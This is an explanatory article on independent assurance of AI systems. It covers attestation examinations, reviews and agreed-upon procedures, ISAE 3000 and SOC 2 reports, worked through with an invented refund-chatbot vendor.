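# Third-party assurance of AI systems: attestation engagements, SOC and ISO audits, and why independent assessments are still few

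## What independent assurance of an AI system is

In third-party assurance of an AI system, an independent auditor gathers evidence about the system, or about how a company runs it, and issues a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Accountants, certification bodies and specialist testing firms offer some version of it.

Customers want independent assurance largely because they can't look inside the software they buy. The Journal of Accountancy reported in *A new frontier* that AI developers rarely let anyone check whether their software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias. Most organisations face this problem because they buy AI and don't build it, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* from techUK, the British technology trade association.

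The buyer has only the vendor's word and whatever outsiders have managed to learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models, explains why neither is enough. The vendor knows the system well but has a stake in how it is judged. Outside assessors may have no such stake, but they often lack the access they need to judge the risk. An audit is an attempt to give an independent assessor that access.

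Tillworth, a company invented for this example, sells online shops an assistant that answers customers' questions by chat and issues refunds. Tillworth pays another firm to use the language model that writes the replies, and it stores the chat logs, which contain names, addresses and complaints. A shop considering signing up would want to know who can read the logs, whether refunds go to the right people in the right amounts, and what happens when the other firm changes its model. Tillworth's sales staff will answer these questions, but the shop has no way to check their answers.

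### Three parties and four parts

Accountants describe assurance as a relationship among three parties. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls them the responsible party, the users and the practitioner. Here Tillworth is the responsible party because it runs the system, the shops are the users, and the auditor is the practitioner.

Either Tillworth or a shop may hire the auditor, or they may do so together, and in every case the auditor has to assess and demonstrate independence. Suppose Tillworth means to put the report on its website, where anyone might read it. ICAEW's guidance is that the auditor should then accept the job only if there is an identifiable typical user, because otherwise the auditor may have no way to judge which benchmarks are suitable. For Tillworth that user is easy to picture: a shop deciding whether to hand over its customers.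 (The customers themselves, whose complaints sit in the logs, also have something at stake. A report written for shops may never reach them.)

Assurance work has four parts, which appear in *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (UK) 3000 (July 2020)*, an international standard that the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, has adopted.

- **Subject.** This is whatever the auditor examines. It could be Tillworth's controls over access to the logs, last quarter's refunds, or the company's policies for managing AI. An auditor's report on one of these tells a shop nothing about the others.
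- **Criteria.** These are the benchmarks for judging the subject. In EY's *AI assessments*, a paper that the accounting firm wrote with two accountancy bodies, suitable criteria are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. "The assistant treats customers fairly" fails as it stands, because two competent auditors could look at the same chats and disagree. "The assistant refunds the price paid, and only within the shop's return period" is something they can both count.
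- **Evidence.** The auditor needs enough of it, and it has to be good enough. The Financial Reporting Council treats these as separate tests, the first of quantity and the second of quality. A hundred assurances from Tillworth's managers would be plenty of evidence of a poor kind.
- **Conclusion.** The auditor states in writing how the subject measures up, with either high confidence or a more limited kind. An auditor who can't get the evidence for that, and can't deal with the gap by qualifying the conclusion, must decline to conclude or withdraw where the law allows.

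Much useful work falls outside this definition. The Financial Reporting Council excludes consulting, and also agreed-upon procedures, in which an accountant carries out checks that the parties have chosen and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. A shop might learn a lot from a consultant's review of Tillworth, but that review would not be assurance.

### Who counts as a third party

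*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, classifies assessments by who controls the assessor and what interest the assessor has in the product. If Tillworth tests its own assistant, that is a first-party assessment, even if it brings in a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. A shop that sends its own security staff to assess Tillworth carries out a second-party assessment, because the shop wants to use the product. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user.

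An outsider is not automatically a third party. If a shop hires a firm to inspect Tillworth on the shop's behalf and under its control, ISO and IEC class the work as second-party. To an accountant, however, a user hiring the auditor is one of the normal ways an assurance engagement begins. Academic writers can be looser still. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party. Read literally, that would include a colleague from another department, though they clearly mean someone more independent. A buyer who sees "third-party assessment" in a brochure should ask who controlled the work.

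### Attestation, certification and technical evaluation

Accountants came to assess computer systems through financial audits. In a financial audit, the auditor reviews management's claims about the company's controls as well as its figures, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024) by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. When a company keeps its books on a computer, some of those controls are computer controls, and when it pays a service provider to process its transactions, some are on the provider's computers. Certified public accountants (CPAs, the licensed accountants of the United States) therefore issue SOC 1 reports on a provider's controls that are relevant to its customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 reports extend the method to matters such as security and privacy.

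The professional rules for attestation are broad enough to cover AI systems. The American standard reproduced as the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, which took effect in June 2001, applies when a CPA reports on a subject, or on a claim about a subject, that is another party's responsibility. That wording does not limit the subject to financial information. CPAs now also use attestation standards for sustainability information. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported such information for 2023 obtained outside assurance over at least part of it.

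In the United States, this kind of work is called an attestation engagement. The term is slightly broader than "assurance". In the glossary from CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, it also covers agreed-upon procedures, which, unlike examinations and reviews, don't end in a conclusion. The shop receives a CPA's report, which is often long.

In certification, an independent body checks a product, process, service or system against stated requirements and issues a certificate confirming that it meets them. ISO writes many of the standards but does not certify anyone, so companies have to go to a separate certification body. The standard mentioned most often for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI.

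"Attestation" can mean a company's own declaration or an independent examination of that declaration, depending on who uses the word. ISO and IEC use it for issuing any statement that requirements have been shown to be met. Under that definition, a certificate is a third-party attestation, and Tillworth's declaration about its own product is a first-party attestation. A CPA would call Tillworth's declaration an assertion, meaning the claim to be examined.

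The two professions can apply the same criteria. EY points out that an accountant could use the international assurance standard to evaluate a company's AI management against ISO/IEC 42001, which a certification body would also use. The two kinds of assessment differ in who does the work, which professional rules they follow, and what the reader receives.

Technical evaluation tests the system itself. A tester might send Tillworth's assistant several thousand scripted refund requests, some of them fraudulent, and count the mistakes. The count is evidence, but it becomes assurance only when an independent person compares it with criteria and gives users a conclusion. Assurance work doesn't always include technical evaluation, since an auditor can examine the policies and approval records around an assistant without ever sending it a message.

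*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists the conditions that traditional audits of aircraft systems meet. The auditors are independent, the process is traceable and follows a standard, and the evidence comes from the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. Measures for responsible AI mostly target lower levels. In a count the paper cites, more than 57% target the model and 3% target the full system. A shop buys the full system, and a high score for the language model doesn't show whether Tillworth's software looks up the right order before paying out.

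### What people mean by "AI audit"

"Audit" means different things to different people. A CPA will think first of financial statements, but EY notes that people sometimes use the word for any evaluation by a third party, including investigative journalism. *Assessing AI* (2025), from the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, criticizes how often auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) are treated as interchangeable. New York City requires a "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, which is a technical evaluation of outcomes: it calculates how often a tool selects people of different groups or how highly it scores them.

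Researchers who have tried to clarify these terms define them differently. For Kim and colleagues, an audit examines an AI system's outcomes, mostly after release and in search of failures, whereas assurance also covers how the system is built, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that others use "audit" for both. Brundage and colleagues do so, applying the word to reviews of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They reserve "verification" for confirming a particular claim and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it.

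The accountants' usage seems to me the most useful of these to borrow, even for people who have no intention of hiring one.

In this usage, an audit of financial statements is one kind of assurance, and work counts as assurance if an independent person reached a conclusion by evaluating evidence against criteria. Kim and colleagues describe assurance as continuous work with stakeholders to reduce risks. By that standard, much of this work would be hard to tell apart from consulting. Whichever usage a vendor prefers, advertising an AI as "audited" tells the buyer very little unless the vendor also names what was examined and the criteria.

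"AI audit" can also mean an audit done with AI, and accounting firms use AI in their audits of financial statements. To keep the two meanings apart, Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which makes accounting and auditing software, told the Journal of Accountancy that she prefers "assurance over AI" for work on the AI itself. But "assurance" is a regulated term in many places, and her company calls its own document an "evaluation report". Davis and colleagues made the same distinction when they screened 4,259 documents for their review, excluding work that used AI only as a tool for evaluating another system.

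### Three questions to ask about an AI system

Sorting assessments by the question they answer is more useful than sorting them by name. EY's 2025 paper sorts them this way into three types. EY has a commercial interest because it sells such assessments, but the division is sound regardless.

A governance assessment checks whether a company has the right policies, processes and people in place to manage its AI. At Tillworth, the assessor would find out who approves changes to the refund rules and who is told when the assistant goes wrong. A conformity assessment checks whether the system complies with a law, regulation, standard or other requirement, such as the privacy rules that apply to the chat logs. A performance assessment measures how well the system does its job, usually in numbers, such as how many refunds were correct and whether the error rate differs between groups of customers.

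EY warns that the types overlap. For example, an assessment of a company's AI management against ISO/IEC 42001 covers both governance and conformity. The types also don't specify who does the assessment, so a company can carry out any of them on itself.

Buyers tend to want to know how well an AI system performs, which may be the hardest answer to get from an accountant. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own body, writes in *Building Trust in AI* (2025) that stakeholders want to know that AI systems and their outputs are reliable, transparent, secure and used responsibly. It lists governance policies, controls over relevant risks, and compliance with regulations among the things AI assurance services address, but not direct measurement of outputs. Good controls ought to make good outputs more likely. Carrie Kostelec of the American Institute of CPAs expects engagements on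 how an AI system functions to be more likely at the companies that develop it, and engagements at companies that deploy it to focus more on governance. Tillworth does not fit neatly into either group, because it developed the assistant but deploys someone else's model.

That model limits what any auditor of Tillworth can conclude. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model underneath. They are arguing for audits of model developers, so they have reason to put it strongly, and an auditor can still learn a good deal by testing the finished assistant. But Tillworth depends on the model's developer. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's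 only recourse was an online form. An auditor could check whether Tillworth has a plan for losing access to its model, but has no right to inspect the company that decides whether that happens.

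## How an assertion-based examination works

Tillworth can ask a CPA to examine its own side of the business, even though it can't give an auditor access to its model supplier. An examination is the strongest form of assurance a CPA offers. In the usual version, called assertion-based, Tillworth makes a written claim, and the CPA gathers evidence about it and gives an opinion.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) publishes the rules in numbered sections with the prefix AT-C, which the Journal of Accountancy describes as building blocks. Section 105 applies to every attestation engagement, section 205 adds the requirements for an assertion-based examination, and others cover a few specific subjects, such as compliance with laws. No section is specific to AI, so Tillworth's auditor would work from the general rules. In a March 2025 letter to the White House's science office, AICPA (2025)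 took the view that CPAs can provide assurance over AI under existing attestation standards.

### Taking the job

Under section 105, the auditor can accept the engagement only if the subject is appropriate, the criteria are suitable and available to readers, and the auditor expects to get the necessary evidence. The auditor must also be independent of Tillworth, and the team as a whole must be competent to do the work.

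The AICPA's *Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review Engagements*, part of a 2018 guide, explains these conditions. Most of its advice also applies to AI, because companies make similarly loose and flattering claims about both subjects.

Tillworth might ask for an opinion only on refunds under $20, knowing that the assistant almost never gets those wrong. The AICPA advises that a subject may not be appropriate if the company has narrowed it to avoid reporting something, particularly if what remains is unlikely to meet readers' needs. A company can also have honest reasons for choosing a narrow subject, but the auditor still has to consider whether readers will think the opinion covers more than it does.

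Evidence can be unavailable for ordinary reasons. The AICPA gives the example of an investor relations department that requests an engagement but has no responsibility for the information. At Tillworth, the marketing team might be in that position. The auditor also considers whether the company's systems leave a trail from the original event to the reported result, whether outside companies will share the evidence they hold, and whether anyone kept the records. If Tillworth deletes its chat logs after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in July can't find out what the assistant told customers in January.

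Tillworth and the auditor then agree on terms in writing. Tillworth may promise to publish the auditor's report wherever it mentions the examination, and to keep the criteria available for as long as the claim is public. A company can edit a web page without the auditor's knowledge, so the AICPA suggests agreeing in advance on how the company will tell the auditor about changes.

### The written assertion

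An assertion can be as short as one sentence and should identify the date or period it covers. The company may put it in a narrative description, a schedule or a letter to the auditor.

Tillworth also needs what accountants call a reasonable basis for its assertion, which hiring an auditor doesn't provide. The Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) illustrates this with an invented day care center, Key. Regulations require two carers for every ten children up to age three. Key's policy is three for every eight, and it advertises that its policies exceed the legal requirements. Customers and regulators ask for a report on whether the advertising is accurate. But Key's management has no reasonable basis for an assertion, so its CPA can offer neither an assertion-based examination nor a review. Key settles for agreed-upon procedures and plans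 to improve its processes until it can support an assertion.

The auditor can give a company limited help with its assertion. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American public companies, still uses an older version of the attestation standards that sets out the limits. A company may hire the auditor to gather information for its assertion, but it has to accept responsibility for the assertion and can't base it solely on the auditor's work. At Tillworth, somebody would need to check the refunds routinely, perhaps using a weekly list of large ones that nobody approved. An AI vendor that has never measured what its product does can't get this kind of examination.

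The auditor has to withdraw if the client is responsible for the subject matter and refuses to provide a written assertion. *Expanding Options for Providing Attestation Services* (Hepp, Reinstein and Weirich, 2022) describes this requirement as one of the main differences from the newer direct examination, which needs no assertion.

### Two candidate assertions

Suppose Tillworth's sales staff have two sentences they would like an auditor to stand behind: "our assistant is fair" and "refunds above $200 are approved by a person". The auditor has to decide whether suitable criteria exist for judging each of them. The AICPA's letter defines the four characteristics that such criteria must have:

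- Relevance: the criteria bear on the subject.
- Objectivity: they are free from bias.
- Measurability: they permit reasonably consistent measurements, in numbers or in words.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that is reasonably likely to affect the decisions of the people who will use the report.

The claim "Our assistant is fair" isn't measurable, because sensible readings of "fair" could easily give opposite results. One auditor might compare how often the assistant grants refunds to customers who write in English and in Spanish. Another might check whether customers with the same complaint got the same answer, and a third might ask customers whether they were treated fairly. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor shouldn't take on work with criteria that vague.

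The sentence also does poorly on objectivity, because Tillworth could wait to see which interpretation made it look best. An auditor can't judge completeness without knowing whom the assistant is supposed to be fair to, because the shops want to stop fraudulent refunds and the customers want prompt ones. The AICPA's sustainability guide includes a similar claim, "we are an ethical company". An auditor can examine that claim only if the company clearly states its criteria and they allow a consistent evaluation.

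Tillworth could therefore define "fair" and try again. The PCAOB's standard allows more than one set of suitable criteria for the same subject. For example, one company might define customer satisfaction as resolving every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another as the number of repeat purchases in the next three months. Tillworth might assert that, in the first half of 2026, the share of valid refund requests that the assistant granted differed by no more than two percentage points between English and Spanish speakers. "Valid" would still need a definition. An auditor could examine this claim even if the figure were uncertain, because under AICPA guidance high uncertainty doesn't by itself make criteria unsuitable, though the company may have to disclose the range. But the new claim is much narrower than "fair", and an auditor ought to object if Tillworth kept that word in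 the headline.

"Refunds above $200 are approved by a person" is a suitable criterion. It is relevant to a shop worried about software issuing refunds it shouldn't, and it doesn't bias the result in Tillworth's favour. It is also measurable, because two auditors with the same payment records would pick out the same refunds and look for the same approvals. To be complete, it has to specify that approval comes before the money is sent, that a script running under an employee's login doesn't count as a person, and that a $300 refund paid in two halves counts as one refund.

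Even then, the claim is modest, because an employee could satisfy it while clicking "approve" forty times a minute or approving the wrong amount. A careful auditor might ask Tillworth to state in the claim what the employee has to check.

Tillworth wrote these criteria itself, which the standards permit as long as the criteria pass the test. Criteria from expert groups that consult the public ordinarily count as suitable. Criteria from bodies designated by the AICPA's council are suitable by definition, and the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) applies this rule to its own criteria. There is no agreed set for AI, but the AICPA says in its letter that CPAs may look to frameworks such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The auditor would still have to evaluate whether the framework can serve as criteria, because a framework with good advice can be too general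 to measure anything against.

Readers need to see the criteria as well. Tillworth could publish its definitions with the assertion, or the auditor could print them in the report. If only certain parties have access to the criteria, the auditor restricts the report to those parties.

### Risk and materiality

Once the assertion is settled, Section 205 requires the auditor to identify and assess the risks of material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for this kind of work, defines a misstatement as a difference between what the company reports and what it would report if it applied the criteria properly. Misstatements include omissions and can be unintentional.

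At Tillworth, the software might ignore the currency and let through a refund of £190, which is worth more than $200. Staff might bypass the assistant by issuing refunds from the payment company's website. After an outage, they might pay refunds before approving them, and a dishonest manager might approve refunds to a personal card. The auditor does more work where these problems are more likely or would matter more.

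A misstatement is material if it would probably influence the people who rely on the report, and auditors consider its nature as well as its size. Suppose Tillworth paid 4,000 refunds above $200 in six months, and three went out without approval during an outage. Few shops would change their minds about Tillworth because of that. But most would want to know if all three had gone to a manager's own card, even though the error rate would be the same.

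### Gathering evidence

Auditors usually combine several ways of gathering evidence. One is inquiry, in which the auditor interviews, for example, the head of support about how approvals work and who handles them during holidays. Inquiry helps the auditor decide what to test, but the people answering have a stake in the result. Another is observation, in which the auditor watches an employee handle a refund. Observation shows only how the process runs while an auditor is present.

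Inspection means examining records. For each refund in a sample, the auditor compares the time of payment with the time of approval and checks that the approver was a real employee with the authority to approve it. Reperformance means independently carrying out a control again. The auditor might apply the $200 rule to the payment company's records and compare the result with the queue that Tillworth's software sent to its staff.

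The auditor has to draw the sample from a list of all refunds paid, with some evidence that the list is complete. A sample drawn from a list of approved refunds can't reveal any that were paid without approval. *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements*, a chapter of Wiley's 2023 guide for practitioners, treats evaluating the reliability of the company's own information as a separate step.

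The evidence an auditor needs also depends on how the assistant is built, even though the written assertion might be the same. Tillworth could enforce the $200 limit in ordinary code that blocks the payment until an employee approves it. An auditor can read that code, try a $201 refund in a test copy, and check whether anyone changed the code during the six months. Tillworth could instead instruct the language model to pass large refunds to a human. The control would then depend on the model's behaviour, and an update by the supplier in April might break something that worked in March. An auditor would want evidence from before and after each update, and would have less reason to treat a few successful tests as typical.

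### Specialists and representations

Many CPAs can't judge such code, so the standards let them use specialists from their own firm or from outside. CPAs already use computer science and security specialists in SOC 2 work, as the AICPA pointed out to the White House. But a firm that knows nothing about machine learning can't rely on specialists alone. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor must know enough to explain the objectives to the specialist and to evaluate whether the work achieved them. If the specialist is from outside the firm, the partner in charge must also consider whether the team can be involved closely enough to accept responsibility for the result.

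Towards the end of the examination, the auditor asks Tillworth's management for written representations. In this letter, managers acknowledge that they are responsible for the subject matter, and typically confirm that they have handed over the relevant records and disclosed any failures they know about. The letter is weak evidence on its own, since a manager who has hidden something can sign a false one, but signing makes the manager answerable for the falsehood.

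If the shop hires the auditor, Tillworth has less reason to cooperate and may refuse to sign the letter. Hepp and colleagues explain that the auditor should then try to get the answers orally, disclose in the report that the letter is missing, and restrict the report's use to the shop. If Tillworth won't answer orally either, the auditor may have to withdraw.

### The report and its four opinions

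In an assertion-based examination, the auditor can give an opinion on the subject itself or on the assertion. In Tillworth's case, the auditor might conclude that people approved refunds above $200 in accordance with the criteria, in all material respects, or that Tillworth's assertion about those refunds is fairly stated, in all material respects.

A qualified or adverse opinion should address the subject rather than the company's assertion, even if the assertion admits the problem. Otherwise, Tillworth could write that people approved all its large refunds except for 900 in March, and receive a clean opinion because that statement is true.

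The auditor can give one of four opinions. The most favorable, an unmodified opinion, means that the auditor got enough evidence and found no material misstatement. Tillworth could still receive it after the three payments during the outage.

The auditor gives a qualified opinion when a problem is material but confined. For example, a software update in March might have switched off the approval step for refunds in euros while the rest of the process worked throughout. The auditor would then conclude that the refunds met the criteria except for that failure. A confined gap in the evidence can also lead to a qualified opinion.

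An auditor gives an adverse opinion when misstatements are both material and pervasive. Suppose the assistant routinely split large refunds into payments of less than $200, and the software checked each payment separately. Most large refunds would have gone out without anyone reviewing them, and the auditor would conclude that Tillworth had not met the criteria.

In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion because evidence is missing and the possible effects are material and pervasive. That might be the case if Tillworth had deleted its approval records for four of the six months, since nobody outside the company could tell whether all the approvals had taken place. The auditor may withdraw from the engagement instead of issuing a disclaimer.

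An unmodified opinion gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026), an examination requires the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The opinion covers only the stated period, so if that period ended before September, a shop that reads the report in October learns nothing from it about September's refunds.

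### Direct examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures

CPAs offer three other kinds of attestation engagement. They differ from the assertion-based examination in who measures the subject, who chooses the tests, and what the auditor may conclude.

| Engagement | Does the company need a written assertion? | Who chooses the tests? | What may the CPA report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based examination (section 205) | Yes | The CPA | An opinion, with reasonable assurance |
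| Direct examination (section 206) | No | The CPA, who also measures the subject | An opinion, with reasonable assurance |
| Review (section 210) | Yes | The CPA, mainly using inquiry and analysis | A conclusion on whether the CPA knows of any material changes needed, with limited assurance |
| Agreed-upon procedures (section 215) | No | The client, usually working with the CPA | Findings only, with no opinion or conclusion |

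The direct examination is the newest of these. The AICPA created it in *SSAE No. 21* (2020), which took effect for reports dated on or after June 15, 2022. The auditor measures the subject against the criteria, so the company doesn't have to. Hepp and colleagues think it would especially help organisations that can't measure something complex in-house, which include quite a few companies that use AI. If Tillworth had never compared how its assistant treats English and Spanish speakers, an auditor could make the comparison and give an opinion on it.

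Before accepting a direct examination, the auditor has to find out why the company hasn't measured the subject itself, or why it has but won't make an assertion, and should weigh the answer. CPAs also can't use a direct examination to report on compliance with regulations, so one wouldn't have helped the day care center.

A review involves less work than an examination and supports a weaker conclusion. If Tillworth asserted that its median refund took nine hours, the auditor could ask how staff calculated the figure and compare it with earlier quarters and with the number of chats. The auditor would then report whether anything they found called for a material change. Under the AICPA's 2026 draft, inquiry alone still isn't enough for a review. But the draft doesn't require the auditor of a review to get evidence that the company's information is accurate and complete, as the auditor of an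 examination must.

If a claim such as "our assistant is fair" is too vague for an examination, it is also too vague for a review. The standards prohibit reviews of some subjects entirely.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client has much more influence over the work. In the Journal of Accountancy's day care example, the client and the CPA work out the tests together, and the client must acknowledge before the report comes out that the tests suit its purpose. In Tillworth's report, the CPA might state that they selected 40 refunds above $200 and found a prior approval for 38. The reader has to decide whether 38 is enough and whether those 40 were the right refunds to look at.

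Tillworth could give such a report to any shop, because the current standards don't require readers to have agreed to the tests. For a vendor that can't yet support an assertion, this may be the most honest option. But a vendor with something to hide could use it to steer the CPA towards easy questions, and a shop that sees a list of findings on a CPA's letterhead can feel reassured without noticing that the report contains no conclusion.

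### The international counterpart

Auditors in many other countries use ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The American rules closely resemble it, and their sections 105, 205 and 210 were based on it, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2016).

The IAASB uses the terms "reasonable assurance engagement" and "limited assurance engagement" for what Americans call an examination and a review. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a greater risk, but the assurance must still be meaningful, which means it is likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance can range from barely meaningful to nearly as strong as an examination, so a business that receives such a report should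 read what the auditor did.

"Attestation" has a narrower meaning under ISAE 3000 than in the United States. It covers only engagements in which someone other than the auditor measures the subject. If the auditor measures it, the engagement is called a direct engagement.

Competent people who aren't accountants can also use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. A specialist AI testing firm could in principle issue a report under it, though it would first have to set up extensive ethics and quality procedures. IAASB (2026) amended the standard's rules on using outside experts for assurance engagements beginning on or after December 15, 2026. AI engagements are likely to rely heavily on such experts.

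### The 2026 proposals

The AICPA is also revising the American standards. On February 5, 2026, AICPA (2026) announced that its Auditing Standards Board had voted to seek comment on changes to the baseline sections and on two new sections about sustainability information. The main draft came out on February 26. A companion draft, AICPA's *Exposure Draft, Proposed SSAE Amendments to SSAEs 18–19, 21* (2026), followed in March to make the other sections consistent with the proposed changes.

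The comment period for the proposed attestation standards (SSAEs) closed on June 30. The AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) lists 23 responses, none of them from AI developers or companies that buy AI. All came from accounting firms, accountants' societies, public-sector auditors and the association of state accountancy boards.

The AICPA expects to adopt the changes in 2027. According to the Journal of Accountancy, they would apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029, with earlier use permitted under certain conditions.

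The AICPA's announcement names sustainability, digital assets, cybersecurity and governance as areas where clients increasingly ask CPAs for more than financial audits, but it doesn't mention AI. Neither do the two articles in which AICPA staff explained the general changes to the Journal's readers. CPAs can still examine AI systems under the general sections, but this revision is unlikely to supply the criteria.

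Some of the general changes could still matter for AI. The Journal of Accountancy describes new requirements for cases where the company uses a specialist to prepare or measure the subject. These would apply to Tillworth if it hired a laboratory to test its assistant and based its assertion on the results. Other requirements would cover an auditor's use of information that someone else has already reported on, which could help when a supplier holds part of the evidence. Under the draft, auditors would also have to do more thorough work on the risks of fraud and lawbreaking.

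In its response, GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, supports the overall approach but objects to some of the wording on when an auditor may withdraw and to the new section on sustainability reviews. That section would require so much work that readers might think these reviews give more assurance than other reviews. GAO considers this an undesirable precedent and would rather have clients who need more assurance pay for an examination. The same argument would arise if the AICPA wrote a section on AI. Grant Thornton's *Comment*, from one of the larger accounting firms, warns that the structure of parts of the draft is unnecessarily complex.

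A separate proposal may affect AI vendors sooner. The Journal of Accountancy reports that, as of December 2026, the profession is taking comments until mid-January on an update to the framework CPAs use to evaluate controls over information systems.

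## What a SOC 2 examination covers when the service uses AI

That framework is the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which CPAs use mostly for SOC 2 examinations. A cautious shop would probably ask Tillworth for a SOC 2 report first. Baker Tilly, an accounting and advisory firm that sells these examinations, says companies with AI products widely use the reports to win customers' trust.

The AICPA introduced SOC 2 in 2011. According to slides from the University of Waterloo's *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025), companies were moving work to cloud providers and wanted assurance that the providers' systems were reliable. Some providers issued reports under a standard meant for financial reporting controls, so the AICPA created separate reports for the two purposes. A SOC 1 report still serves customers' financial audits. A SOC 3 report covers the same subjects as a SOC 2 report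 but leaves out the detailed controls and tests, so a company can publish it. "SOC 2+" is an informal name for a SOC 2 examination in which the auditor also applies criteria from another framework.

### Inside the report

A SOC 2 examination is assertion-based, and the assertion covers much more than the sentence about refunds above $200. Tillworth's management would assert that its description of the system follows the AICPA's criteria for such descriptions. It would also assert that its controls give reasonable assurance that the company meets its "service commitments and system requirements", meaning the promises Tillworth makes to customers and what the system must do for Tillworth to keep them.

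What the auditor tests depends largely on those promises. Suppose Tillworth's contract commits it to deleting chats after 30 days but doesn't mention training AI models on them. The auditor would test the deletion but might have no reason to ask about training. Tillworth could then receive an unmodified opinion while training on every chat it stores, and a shop that took the report to mean its chats weren't used for training would have misread it.

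Tillworth also writes the system description, which explains the service, the commitments, the people and procedures involved, and the main components. Crowe, another accounting firm, notes that the AICPA has expanded its guidance on how much to include about software, infrastructure and data. For a shop, the description is the best place to find out which company runs the language model and what data Tillworth sends to it.

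Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The security criteria, known as the common criteria, fall into nine groups, CC1 to CC9, which range from management's ethics to dealings with vendors. For each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus" to consider when judging whether the company meets it.

Tillworth chooses its own controls, because the criteria specify only outcomes. The auditor lists the controls in the report, with the tests and their results. For example, one criterion calls for a company to grant and remove access according to people's roles. Tillworth's control might be to close a departing employee's accounts within one working day. The auditor could pick 15 people from the list of everyone who left during the period and compare each departure date with the date the person's accounts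 closed. If one account stayed open for nine days, the auditor would report a deviation.

A few deviations don't necessarily change the opinion, so a shop that reads only the opinion may never learn about that account. EY surveyed more than 2,000 SOC reports that supported customers' 2024 and 2025 financial audits for *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting*. Problems like this one, with logical access (who can get into which systems), made up 40% of the deviations in the SOC 2 reports.

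Only a CPA can issue a SOC 2 report. The report isn't a certificate, although many companies wrongly advertise it as one, according to the Waterloo slides. A company can receive a SOC 2 report with an adverse opinion. Quality also varies, and the Journal of Accountancy reports in *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that the growing volume of SOC 2 work has raised new concerns.

### Type 1 and Type 2

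In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description and on whether the controls are suitably designed, as of one date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, commonly six or twelve months, and includes the auditor's tests of how they operated.

The difference between Type 1 and Type 2 reports matters a lot for AI because the models change often. A Type 1 report as of June 30 could confirm that Tillworth has a sensible procedure for testing a new version of the language model. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would check whether Tillworth followed that procedure when the supplier replaced the model in April.

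Even a Type 2 auditor can't test whether a control works if it wasn't needed during the period. If Tillworth changed no models in that time, the auditor should report that there was nothing to test, and the shop still won't know whether the procedure works. For the months after the period ends, companies often issue a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. The letter contains no opinion from the auditor.

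### Drawing the boundary

The auditor's opinion covers only the system that Tillworth describes, so Tillworth has to decide where that system ends. *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG's announcement of a webcast, lists several ways a company might use AI: in delivering the service, operating controls, developing software, monitoring, and through its vendors. Not all of these uses will matter to the examination. AI that writes Tillworth's advertisements can stay outside the boundary if it never touches the service or its data. An AI tool that rewrites the refund code is harder to exclude because it can change what the service does.

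Suppose Tillworth has also trained its own small model on old chats to flag refund requests that look fraudulent. Tillworth's boundary might then look like this.

| Part of the service | Who controls it | Place in Tillworth's SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Chat software, refund code, and the instructions sent to the language model | Tillworth | Inside the boundary; the auditor tests the controls |
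| Stored chats and the fraud model | Tillworth | Inside the boundary; the auditor tests the controls |
| Language model | Outside provider | Named in the description, with the provider's controls probably excluded |
| Servers and payment processing | Other outside companies | Named in the description, with their controls probably excluded |
| Shop employees' accounts and each shop's refund rules | The shops | Controls the shops are expected to operate; the auditor doesn't test them |
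| AI for writing advertisements | Tillworth's marketing team | Outside the boundary |

The model provider receives customers' names and complaints, and Tillworth can't keep those confidential unless the provider does too. Accountants call such a company a subservice organisation rather than an ordinary vendor, because the service depends on its controls as well as Tillworth's. The two can be difficult to tell apart, and Grant Thornton lists the distinction among the subjects that the AICPA clarified in its revised SOC 2 guide. Speakers at EY's conference, discussing the equivalent question for SOC 1, suggested that providers of online software and cloud systems are often subservice organisations.

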